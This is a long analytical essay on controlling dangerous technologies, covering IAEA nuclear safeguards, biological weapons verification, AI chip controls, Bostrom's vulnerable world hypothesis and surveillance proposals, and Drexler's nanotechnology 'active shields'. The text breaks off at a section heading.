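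This accounting works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, and less well for liquids and powders. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg a year.

To judge how much uncertainty matters, inspectors use the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in manufacturing. The IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms gives these values, along with the time a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb:

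| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound, 1–3 months in used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | the same |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |

The 80 kg of uncertain plutonium would therefore be ten significant quantities. Some critics argue that the official quantities are too high, because a skilled designer could build a weapon with less.

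The conversion times assume that the state has already tested its methods and built the rest of the bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the rule that the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the conversion time. A warning, like an immune response, is useful only if it comes before the threat has grown too far. The IAEA may accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

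Since 1997 states have also been able to accept an Additional Protocol. It requires them to report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge manufacture, and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. According to the IAEA, 136 states had one in force by about 2021, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. Some regions add a second set of inspectors. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other, and the European Union has its own system, Euratom (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024*, 2024).

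The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities the previous year. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that the agency reached conclusions about 179 states. But the agency cannot force its way into a building or punish anyone. Its 35-member Board of Governors can find a state in breach and refer it to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. Detection is centralised, but punishment requires rival powers to agree on it and individual states to carry it out.

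### The record so far

Nine states have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or even 25 might have them in the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Limiting the number of nuclear states matters because each one adds to the total risk, as with the hundred laboratories. If each state had an independent 1% chance per year of a catastrophic accident, the yearly chance of at least one accident would be about 9% with nine states and about 22% with 25.

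Safeguards only partly explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. Many states that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead, gave in to American pressure, or found the project too expensive. Kennedy was also describing a danger he wanted to prevent. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty, since India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal. The IAEA applies safeguards only to specific items in India, Israel and Pakistan, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

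Iraq was in good standing under the safeguards system. Inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha and reported nothing missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a large secret programme, partly at Tuwaitha itself. It included machines that separate uranium isotopes with electromagnets, a Manhattan Project method that Western experts considered obsolete. The accounts had been roughly right about the material Iraq declared, but nobody was looking for what it hadn't declared. This failure led to the Additional Protocol.

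Detection worked in North Korea. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis of samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites, and the Security Council did little more than ask it to reconsider. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme for some years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

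Iran is still a member. By June 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its obligations. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors have still not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

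A second war began in February 2026. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. When the Council met in October, Russia and China voted against adopting its agenda.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% in June 2025. At 60% enrichment, this would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In a restricted report of 13 November 2026, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency still could not establish where the uranium was or what condition it was in. Inspectors had been unable to verify it for 17 months, while the conversion time for a pure compound of such uranium is one to three weeks. That is a serious failure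 of monitoring, but as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out, it is not evidence that Iran has diverted the material.

The attacks damaged Iran's nuclear sites, but they also led to inspectors losing their access. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes, and says it need not accept full monitoring while it is under threat of attack. Ebrahim Rezaei, a lawmaker who calls membership of the treaty meaningless, wrote on X that membership had protected neither the country nor its nuclear sites, as Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports. On 23 November the head of parliament's security committee said parliament would urgently pass a withdrawal bill once the country's leadership decided to leave, according to Vesti.bg's *Iran's parliament is ready to urgently adopt a law on leaving the NPT* (2026). Iran denies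 that it wants a bomb. But the episode gives any government that fears an attack a reason to tell inspectors less, because a declared site is also a target.

All three cases confirm the consultants' fears about national ownership. But the consultants expected inspection to provide no security at all, and having nine nuclear-armed states after eighty years is much better than that.

### The conditions behind the success

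Nuclear material is scarce, and nobody can grow more of it. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a bomb-maker needs tonnes of uranium and a way to enrich it, or a reactor to make plutonium.

The facilities have also tended to be large. Barnard and colleagues described the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as huge and power-intensive, but warned that this was "not a law of nature". Modern centrifuge plants are indeed much smaller, and Iran built one inside a mountain at Fordow. Safeguards now rely more on declarations, intelligence and access to suspicious sites than they did when plants were hard to hide.

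The third condition is that ordinary people have no use for nuclear material. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* notes that the average person has no private reason to trade in uranium or do anything that looks like a nuclear test. The IAEA can therefore monitor nearly all the relevant activity without surveillance of the public.

### Biology fails all three tests

Pathogens occur in nature and multiply. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a single vial and destroy it just as quickly, so comparing receipts with shipments reveals very little, and no fixed amount could serve as a significant quantity. Even an honest laboratory can be wrong about what it holds. Foresight Institute recounts that in 2015 the US military's Dugway Proving Ground sent laboratories in eight states live anthrax spores that its staff thought were inactive. An inspector who checked only the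 shipping records would have found nothing wrong.

Work on biological weapons needs little space and uses much of the same equipment as vaccine research. Medicine, farming and brewing all depend on growing microbes, so an inspector would have to look inside many laboratories that do only legitimate work.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no verification body. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because US officials doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared that they would expose commercial secrets.

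The physical difficulties don't fully explain this gap. Chemicals are also common and have many peaceful uses, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, which oversaw the destruction of every stockpile its members declared. That system is also imperfect, since Syria kept some chemical weapons back. Biological inspectors might similarly make a programme on the Soviet scale harder to hide. They would be much less likely to find four people in a rented laboratory, which by Peterson and colleagues' estimate would still take something close to a surveillance state.

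### Chips are a partial fit

AI chips look more like uranium. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply of chips or require chipmakers to keep track of them. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022. Vitalik Buterin has suggested using control over this hardware to enable a pause.

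Chips resemble nuclear material only up to a point. They are small enough to smuggle, and US prosecutors have charged people with smuggling them. Businesses and universities also have ordinary uses for chips, so possessing them doesn't show that someone intends to misuse them. International ownership of uranium mines was meant to solve this problem for uranium.

The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model also falls over time as programmers find ways to do more with the same hardware, whereas the significant quantity of plutonium depends on physics and changes little. If a dangerous model took 10,000 chips to train today and the number needed halved every year, about ten chips would be enough after ten years. Inspectors who still looked only for large data centres would miss the training.

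Controlling chips also does little to limit the spread or use of models that already exist. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains its parameters can copy them, and running a copy takes far less hardware than training the original.

Central control therefore suits some technologies much better than others. An agency modelled on the IAEA could plausibly monitor the largest AI training projects, at least as long as they need so many chips. It would need quite different methods to find small biological laboratories, and it might have to intrude on far more people than uranium inspectors have.

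## Bostrom's proposal for worldwide preventive policing

A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and nuclear safeguards depend on this. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if bombs had been easy to make. He argues that a general defence against such technologies would need far more policing, and far more authority over states, than exists anywhere today.

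### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than good policy. No ball can go back into the urn, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

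His main example, "easy nukes", starts from a real event in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. To persuade his colleagues not to publish similar work, Szilard would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. If the US government closed every physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. The government could ban glass and seize batteries, but some people would hide them.

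In the optimistic version of this story, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live without glass or electricity under police who raid homes and may execute offenders on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

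- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

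He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Different vulnerabilities need different remedies

| Example | Who causes the damage | Why they do it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A few of the very many people who could | Hatred, extortion, delusion, curiosity | Preventive policing |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states | Each fears that its rival will attack first | Global governance |
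| Worse global warming | Billions of people and firms | Each gains a little from a slightly harmful act | Global governance |
| Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning users of a new technology | Nobody knows about the danger | Caution and risk assessment |

During the Cold War, missile submarines helped to deter a nuclear attack because they could survive it and retaliate. In his "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track, so that whoever attacked first would escape largely unharmed. Better policing at home would not help, because the danger comes from the states themselves. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states with strong control over their own people, so more surveillance might even make such wars worse.

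In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but calculations can be wrong. Before the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons. They assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction, but it did, and the yield was 15 megatons.

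Some vulnerabilities need both policing and governance. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to stop its own citizens from releasing it. This is a weakest-link problem. A state might have a respectable reason for refusing to monitor its citizens, such as a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom argues that other states would then need some way to compel it.

Bostrom considers milder remedies first. Ending all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is sensible, but it fails if protection remains much harder than destruction. Deterrence does not work on people who are willing to die.

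Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people, the apocalyptic residual, would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%. His reason is that nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. Devastating civilisation might take a thousand attackers or only one. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale covering six powers of ten, halving the number of attackers is a shift of only 0.3 of a power of ten, or 5% of the scale. On a scale covering three powers of ten, the same shift is 10%.

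### Why stopping most attackers may not be enough

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. A rate of one in a million would mean one resident in the city of a million people and 8,000 people among the world's roughly 8 billion. Suppose each of them makes one attempt, and the police have the same independent chance of stopping each attempt.

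| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes | Chance that none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 92% |

If a single successful attempt would kill billions, only the last column matters. To reduce the risk to 1%, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000, which no police force comes close to achieving for any crime.

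Suppose instead that each attacker has a bomb that destroys one city and kills half a million people. Without policing, 8,000 bombs would kill 4 billion. If the police stopped 99% of them, 40 million people would die, a toll between those of the two world wars but only 0.5% of humanity. Stopping just over 70% of the attackers would keep deaths below the 15% threshold, though the economy might still collapse as people fled the remaining cities, and new attackers would appear the next year. Still, this suggests that near-perfect policing is needed mainly against technologies that let one person kill billions, and less against easy nukes, the example Bostrom uses to introduce the need for such policing.

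### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive prevention might look like, Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, including hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station". An official there can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

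Bostrom calculates that monitoring everybody would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. That is a hypothetical future price, and for 8 billion people it comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many forms of crime.

The number of officials needed depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags each person once every ten years, and an official needs ten minutes to check each case, there would be about 2.2 million cases a day, which some 46,000 officials could handle in eight-hour shifts. If it wrongly flags each person once a week, the system would need about 24 million officials. A system that has to recognise every route to mass destruction, including ones nobody has seen before, may well produce many false alarms.

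The system has several safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and human overseers watch the officials. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised version of each suspicious recording, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten think it deserves investigation. Detection would remain centralised, but citizens would share in the decision to investigate. The panel could work well even with mediocre judges. If each citizen independently recognised a real plot only one time in five, at least ten of them would do so in 99.8% of cases. But their errors might not be independent, since a weapon disguised as a kitchen appliance might fool all 100.

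Bostrom also suggests "structured transparency", which would require several independent parties to agree before the system could operate and would show each decision-maker only the information she legitimately needs. Like the rule that two of five clinics must agree on a quarantine, this makes misuse harder but adds ways for the defence to fail. A single party that refused consent, on principle or because an attacker had bribed it, could leave everyone unprotected.

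Bostrom thinks that after a few major cities were destroyed, the public would probably also accept cruder measures, such as jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. He adds that a partial version of the Panopticon could replace prison, with tags only for people on a list of suspects.

### What the argument establishes

Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. His argument is conditional:

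1. Someone may discover an easy way for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction.
2. If very many people can use it, some of them will.
3. Secrecy, control of materials and deterrence will not work against every such discovery, and a technical defence may not exist.
4. A general ability to survive such discoveries therefore requires extremely effective preventive policing everywhere, and global governance wherever states would not provide it themselves.

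The argument gives a reason to develop these capacities, and Bostrom says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the dangers of surveillance and world government because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are minor. He gives no verdict on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. A reader of the EA Forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains in a comment that it argues against Bostrom as if he advocated positions that he only analyses.

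Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of biological materials. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not need their own DNA synthesis machines.

A dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, while a worldwide surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused. This part of his argument is harder to accept, because society would run the risks of having such a system before knowing whether it would ever need one.

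### A single government that can fail

Bostrom himself says that global governance could create a world order with a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better alternative.

The economist Robin Hanson takes this worry further in the Overcoming Bias post *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*. He imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies the first time it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about 1,000 safe months in a row. A government that controls the whole world likewise has to avoid every fatal mood or misjudgment for as long as civilisation is to last. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a fatal decision each year, it would have a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 37% chance of surviving a millennium.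 In a sufficiently decentralised world, other powers replace one that destroys itself. Hanson tentatively guesses that central government is the largest such danger in civilisation's future.

The argument depends on powers being able to destroy themselves without destroying everyone else. If every state could release a pathogen that killed billions, a suicidal mood in any one of 200 independent states could cause that catastrophe in any year. Decentralisation would therefore increase the danger in a world with a black ball, even though it protects against suicide in the world Hanson describes. Hanson also says that people survive their moods partly because their minds are divided and a majority seldom wants to die. A world government with divided powers might gain some of the same protection. A reader similarly commented under his post that constitutions can require a political mood to last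 for years before it controls a legislature.

In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds a possibility he had missed: a world government that is competent but has bad values. Division of powers would protect less against a bad goal that most officials shared.

Tyranny might also last longer without rival states. A post on Econlib (2005) argues that totalitarian regimes depend on finding loyal successors, but must expose candidates to the outside world or fall dangerously behind their rivals, and that this exposure weakens the candidates' faith in the regime. Under a world government, there would be no outside world to expose them to. Its subjects would also be unable to leave, as the legal scholar Ilya Somin points out in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*.

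Bostrom's partial answer is that his argument supports only narrow powers. States would have to suppress only acts that nearly everybody condemns, and a global authority would have to settle only disputes that threaten civilisation. These limits would be hard to maintain, because an authority that can force a large state to monitor all its citizens can probably force it to do other things too. Bostrom also accepts that one superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency would, in theory, be sufficient for his argument, which is unlikely to reassure people who fear capture.

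### Who would control the surveillance

A surveillance system on standby creates what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only need to switch it on. He quotes the privacy analyst Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that officials use lawfully for years, until power passes to people who would turn them against the public. Privacy safeguards can also disappear quickly, as they did when the American Thinthread programme was replaced by a successor that lacked them.

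Bostrom also replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and so reduce the overall risk of tyranny. He adds that even if surveillance increased that risk, the protection might be worth it.

Both replies depend on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a discovery that lets individuals devastate civilisation, and the Panopticon would prevent the disaster half the time, reducing the risk of devastation by five percentage points. If it raises the risk of lasting global tyranny by more than five points, and tyranny is at least as bad as devastation, society should not build it. Tyranny might well be worse. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well below extinction, so civilisation could recover, whereas a tyranny with perfect surveillance might never end. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*,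 weighs the benefits and drawbacks and concludes that, as things stand, worldwide real-time surveillance is not a good idea.

The people who run the system may also be dangerous. Borders, in *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, argues that politics rewards arrogance and sociopathy, and that states have killed far more people than individuals or companies have. His main example of regulators causing a catastrophe is Covid-19, which he says came from government-funded research in Wuhan, but that origin remains disputed. The historical record of mass killing by states is better evidence for his argument. Bostrom describes a related vulnerability in a footnote. At present a ruler who killed much of the population would usually provoke revolts and ruin the economy, but robot workers and a centralised AI police force could remove those restraints. He thinks these technologies would often weaken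 a ruler's reasons for killing too, since the ruler would be secure and rich without it.

Surveillance might also create some of the attackers it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If policing made societies more oppressive, it could radicalise more people, which would seem to justify more policing.

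A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens. Bostrom's logarithmic calculation also suggests that the effect is small, because if halving the number of attackers reduces the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling the number should not increase the risk by much more. But the calculation applies only before anyone knows how destructive the technology is. If one success is known to be fatal, and the police already stop nearly every attempt, doubling the number of attackers almost doubles the remaining risk.

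### Is the urn a good model of technology?

Ćirković also objects to the urn because it treats inventions as random draws. Each technology builds on earlier ones, so he proposes a map of possible technologies that would show the dangerous ones before anybody develops them. He says a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every detail of every part, because he understands how the main groups of parts fit together. Researchers and governments could use a similarly broad map to avoid black balls without watching everyone.

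Bostrom partly anticipates this when he allows that people may sometimes get clues about a ball's colour before they draw it. A map would help laboratories and funders that want to avoid danger, but it would also help the apocalyptic residual find dangerous technologies, which is Szilard's dilemma again. Keeping the map secret would require an authority to guard it and to decide which research to stop.

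Manheim addresses a different omission in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, arguing that civilisation could collapse without ever drawing a black ball, because white and grey balls can accumulate into a system too fragile to survive a shock. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow what it lacked from neighbours. A modern farm may depend on satellites, chip factories and distant servers. Each extra essential part raises a system's chance of failing, just as each extra laboratory with a stock of the virus raises the chance of a leak.

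Dependence on a single source can be hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut down. Manheim argues that companies underinvest in resilience because a company can lose no more than its own existence, even though its failure also harms others. Moderate precautions can make matters worse, because if they prevent small failures, people may build larger and more connected systems before discovering a weakness.

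He admits that his hypothesis depends on several assumptions, including that efficiency continues to take priority over robustness in at least one critical system and that some weaknesses remain hard to find. Computer networks seem to be a counterexample because engineers have made them robust. He replies that engineers designed them to survive expected faults, so they may not survive unexpected ones.

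Manheim considers his hypothesis compatible with the vulnerable world hypothesis, and he agrees that global governance could help. But preventive policing would not help, because nobody in his scenario intends harm. A worldwide Panopticon might add to the problem he describes, because if every police force came to rely on the same tags, software and data centres, and lost its older skills, one outage would leave the whole world unprotected.

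### Could a decentralised defence handle easy nukes?

The commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment would deal with a biological black ball without mass surveillance. People could use them without anybody's permission, and they would work whatever the attacker's motives. But vaccines cannot stop a nuclear explosion, and Bostrom suggests that a technology to protect against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

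Borders recommends reducing the number of people willing to use violence and having more people with basic morals check up on one another. Neighbours might notice a plot that a distant official would miss. But neighbours would have to stop nearly all attackers, and Borders concedes that morality can only reduce the danger.

Spreading people out would save more lives. Suppose a small bomb kills everyone within 2 km, an area of about 12.6 square kilometres. In a dense city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, it would kill about 126,000. If humanity lived evenly across the world's habitable land, at roughly 80 people per square kilometre, the same bomb would kill about 1,000. Excluding fallout, 8,000 such bombs would then kill about 8 million people instead of a billion. People would leave the cities on their own, so no authority would have to organise this. But they would lose most of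 what cities make possible, and world GDP could easily fall by more than half for over a decade, which Bostrom also counts as devastation.

The Panopticon might not stop the easiest nukes either. Bostrom says that interception depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they differ from behaviour that society wants to allow. If someone could join a battery to a piece of metal between two sheets of glass in ten seconds, an official who needed ten minutes to review the recording would be too late. Confiscating the materials might help, but the police would have to find nearly every window and battery in the world. Preventive policing is most likely to work against weapons that many people could make but that take days or weeks of recognisable work, such as an engineered virus.

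## Active shields against nanotechnology and engineered pathogens

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler predicted assemblers, machines too small to see that would build things molecule by molecule. Some might be replicators, which make copies of themselves, and a replicator that fed on ordinary living matter could spread like a germ. Drexler thought that only universal policing on a totalitarian scale could stop everyone from building such machines, and that a government with that power would be about as dangerous as the machines. He proposed protecting the world with other tiny machines, which would hunt dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria, and he hoped this would make such policing unnecessary.

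### Why Drexler doubted arms control

Drexler considered a verified worldwide ban on nanotechnology and gave two reasons why it would fail. First, a treaty can clearly define nuclear weapons because they need particular isotopes of rare metals, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical or commercial benefits, and no step is a natural place to stop. Second, nuclear reactors and weapons are large, which limits the size of the force a state can hide from inspectors, while replicators would be microscopic. To verify a ban, each side's experts would have to inspect the other's laboratories constantly. Drexler thought this would require the two sides to work as closely as if they were developing the technology together.

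He also rejected a balance of power. During the Cold War a country could fall several years behind its rival and still defend itself, but with fast replicators he thought a lag of one day might be fatal. Attackers would also have a head start, because a dangerous replicator is much simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system.

Drexler suggested buying time by giving people assemblers that could make only certain products, and sealed laboratories the size of a thumb for everything else. Each laboratory would have a working space no wider than a human hair, surrounded by sensors and a charge that would burn the contents if anyone broke in. Engineers, hackers and hobbyists could design replicators and defences inside these laboratories and set them against one another. This part of his plan is thoroughly decentralised and, like the immune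 system, generates many varied defenders and keeps the ones that work.

### Two ways to build a shield

Drexler defines an active shield as an automated or semi-automated system that protects without threatening anyone. His most detailed example is a defence against nuclear missiles. Sensors in space would detect the launch of roughly a thousand missiles, software would assess whether it looked like a first strike, and interceptors would destroy the missiles. Because the system would fire only at massive flights of missiles, its builders could not use it to attack a rival or blockade space. They could even design it so that it could not distinguish one side's missiles from the other's. No general would command it day to day, and Drexler compared it to a sea or a mountain range that gives both sides some protection.

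An attacker who knew the threshold that makes this shield harmless could evade the shield by launching missiles in smaller groups. If the builders lowered the threshold far enough to stop that, the shield might start shooting down ordinary rockets.

Drexler saw two ways to build active shields. The cooperating democracies could build them alone and let other countries inspect key designs, components and production steps to verify what the shields would and would not do. Or they could build them jointly with other countries, sharing only as much technology as cooperation and verification required.

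A shield built by the democracies alone would be a centralised defence, even if nobody commanded it after deployment, because one alliance would choose the rules, make the machines and deploy them over everyone else. Foreign inspectors could examine the design but not veto it. A joint project would let more governments help choose the rules, but the result would still be one system.

Drexler's reasons for expecting shields to win also rely on a dominant power. Some of his reasons are general, such as the defenders' knowledge of their own ground and the long success of living things against microbes. But he admitted that nobody could easily foresee who would win an unlimited arms race if several powers had assemblers. He expected the "leading force", whoever developed assemblers first, to have an overwhelming advantage for a time and probably use it to stop rivals from catching up. If it also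 had automated engineers that worked a million times faster than people, one year's work would put its shields a million years ahead. The shields would then face only attacks prepared in secret inside the protected territory. Drexler's argument gives much less reason for confidence if many independent powers have assemblers.

### Joy's objection and Kurzweil's answer

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in an essay in *Wired* in April 2000 that a shield could develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. He argued that society should give up research into molecular nanotechnology and some other fields. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote a later remark in which he called such a defence "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

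The vertebrate immune system gives Joy's worry some support, since it attacks the body if it loses just one type of regulatory cell. A species survives the deaths of individuals with autoimmune diseases, but a shield that covered the whole planet would have no backup.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the danger but not the remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that banning a broad field would drive the research underground and leave the least responsible people with a monopoly on deadly expertise. He wanted researchers to give up only narrow areas of work, such as building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He also called for regulators, computer-assisted surveillance and "immune" responses designed for each technology, an approach he thought had largely worked against computer viruses.

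Kurzweil also favoured the broadcast architecture, a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which replicators must get the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server instead of carrying them. The design fails safely if the server breaks down, because the replicators stop multiplying, but an attacker who captures the server could turn every replicator that depends on it into a weapon. Living cells carry their own DNA, so nobody can control a natural pathogen this way.

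Freitas and Merkle make a related case against relinquishment. They argue that attempts to block the research will fail, and that until then they will mostly slow down responsible people, including those who work on defences. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who blames an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets for the fact that German missiles later bombarded London, rather than British missiles bombarding Germany. A single law can hardly explain that much, but the general point is reasonable.

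It is harder to reconcile with their own proposal, a moratorium or legal ban on the most dangerous kinds of nanotechnology, such as machines that forage for themselves. If bans fail, this one should fail too. Their best reply is that a narrow ban burdens honest people very little, because safer machines could make the same products, so fewer people would have a reason to break it. To deal with people who break it anyway, they recommend better monitoring and defences already in place. By late 2003 Joy had moved somewhat towards their position. They quote him as saying that society should do whatever it can "to give the good guys a head start".

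### Fifty doublings in ninety minutes

Joy's opponents still had to explain why a defence should be in place before any attack. Kurzweil (2006) gives the clearest reason. Replicators that spread outwards from one place would move slowly, so people would see them coming. He was more afraid of replicators that first multiplied in secret until they had used one in a thousand trillion of the biosphere's carbon atoms, and settled thinly over the whole Earth. On some signal, they would all begin to copy themselves where they were. He estimated that they would then destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes.

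Fifty doublings multiply a population by 2⁵⁰, about 1.1 quadrillion, enough to turn that seed into the entire biosphere. For all fifty to fit into 90 minutes, each has to take 108 seconds.

| Minutes after the signal | Doublings | Share of the biosphere's carbon used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 trillion |
| 18 | 10 | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 36 | 20 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 54 | 30 | 1 in 1 million |
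| 72 | 40 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90 | 50 | all of it |

Somebody who noticed the attack when a thousandth of the biosphere was gone would have 18 minutes left. Nobody could design a defence in that time, and few governments could agree to use one. The human body's adaptive immune response, which takes days to mobilise, would also be far too slow.

The seed would also be very hard to find. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Freitas (2000) uses a figure of about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg for the carbon in living things. The replicators would need only about a kilogram of that carbon.

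Kurzweil concluded that the world would eventually need an immune system made of nanotechnology. But he recognized that if the defending machines could also replicate, deploying them would look just like the first, secret stage of an attack. A rival government that found them in its soil would have no easy way to tell whether they were defensive or hostile. Kurzweil offered no test for telling them apart and said only that people must ensure the immune system is friendly.

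### What would slow the replicators down

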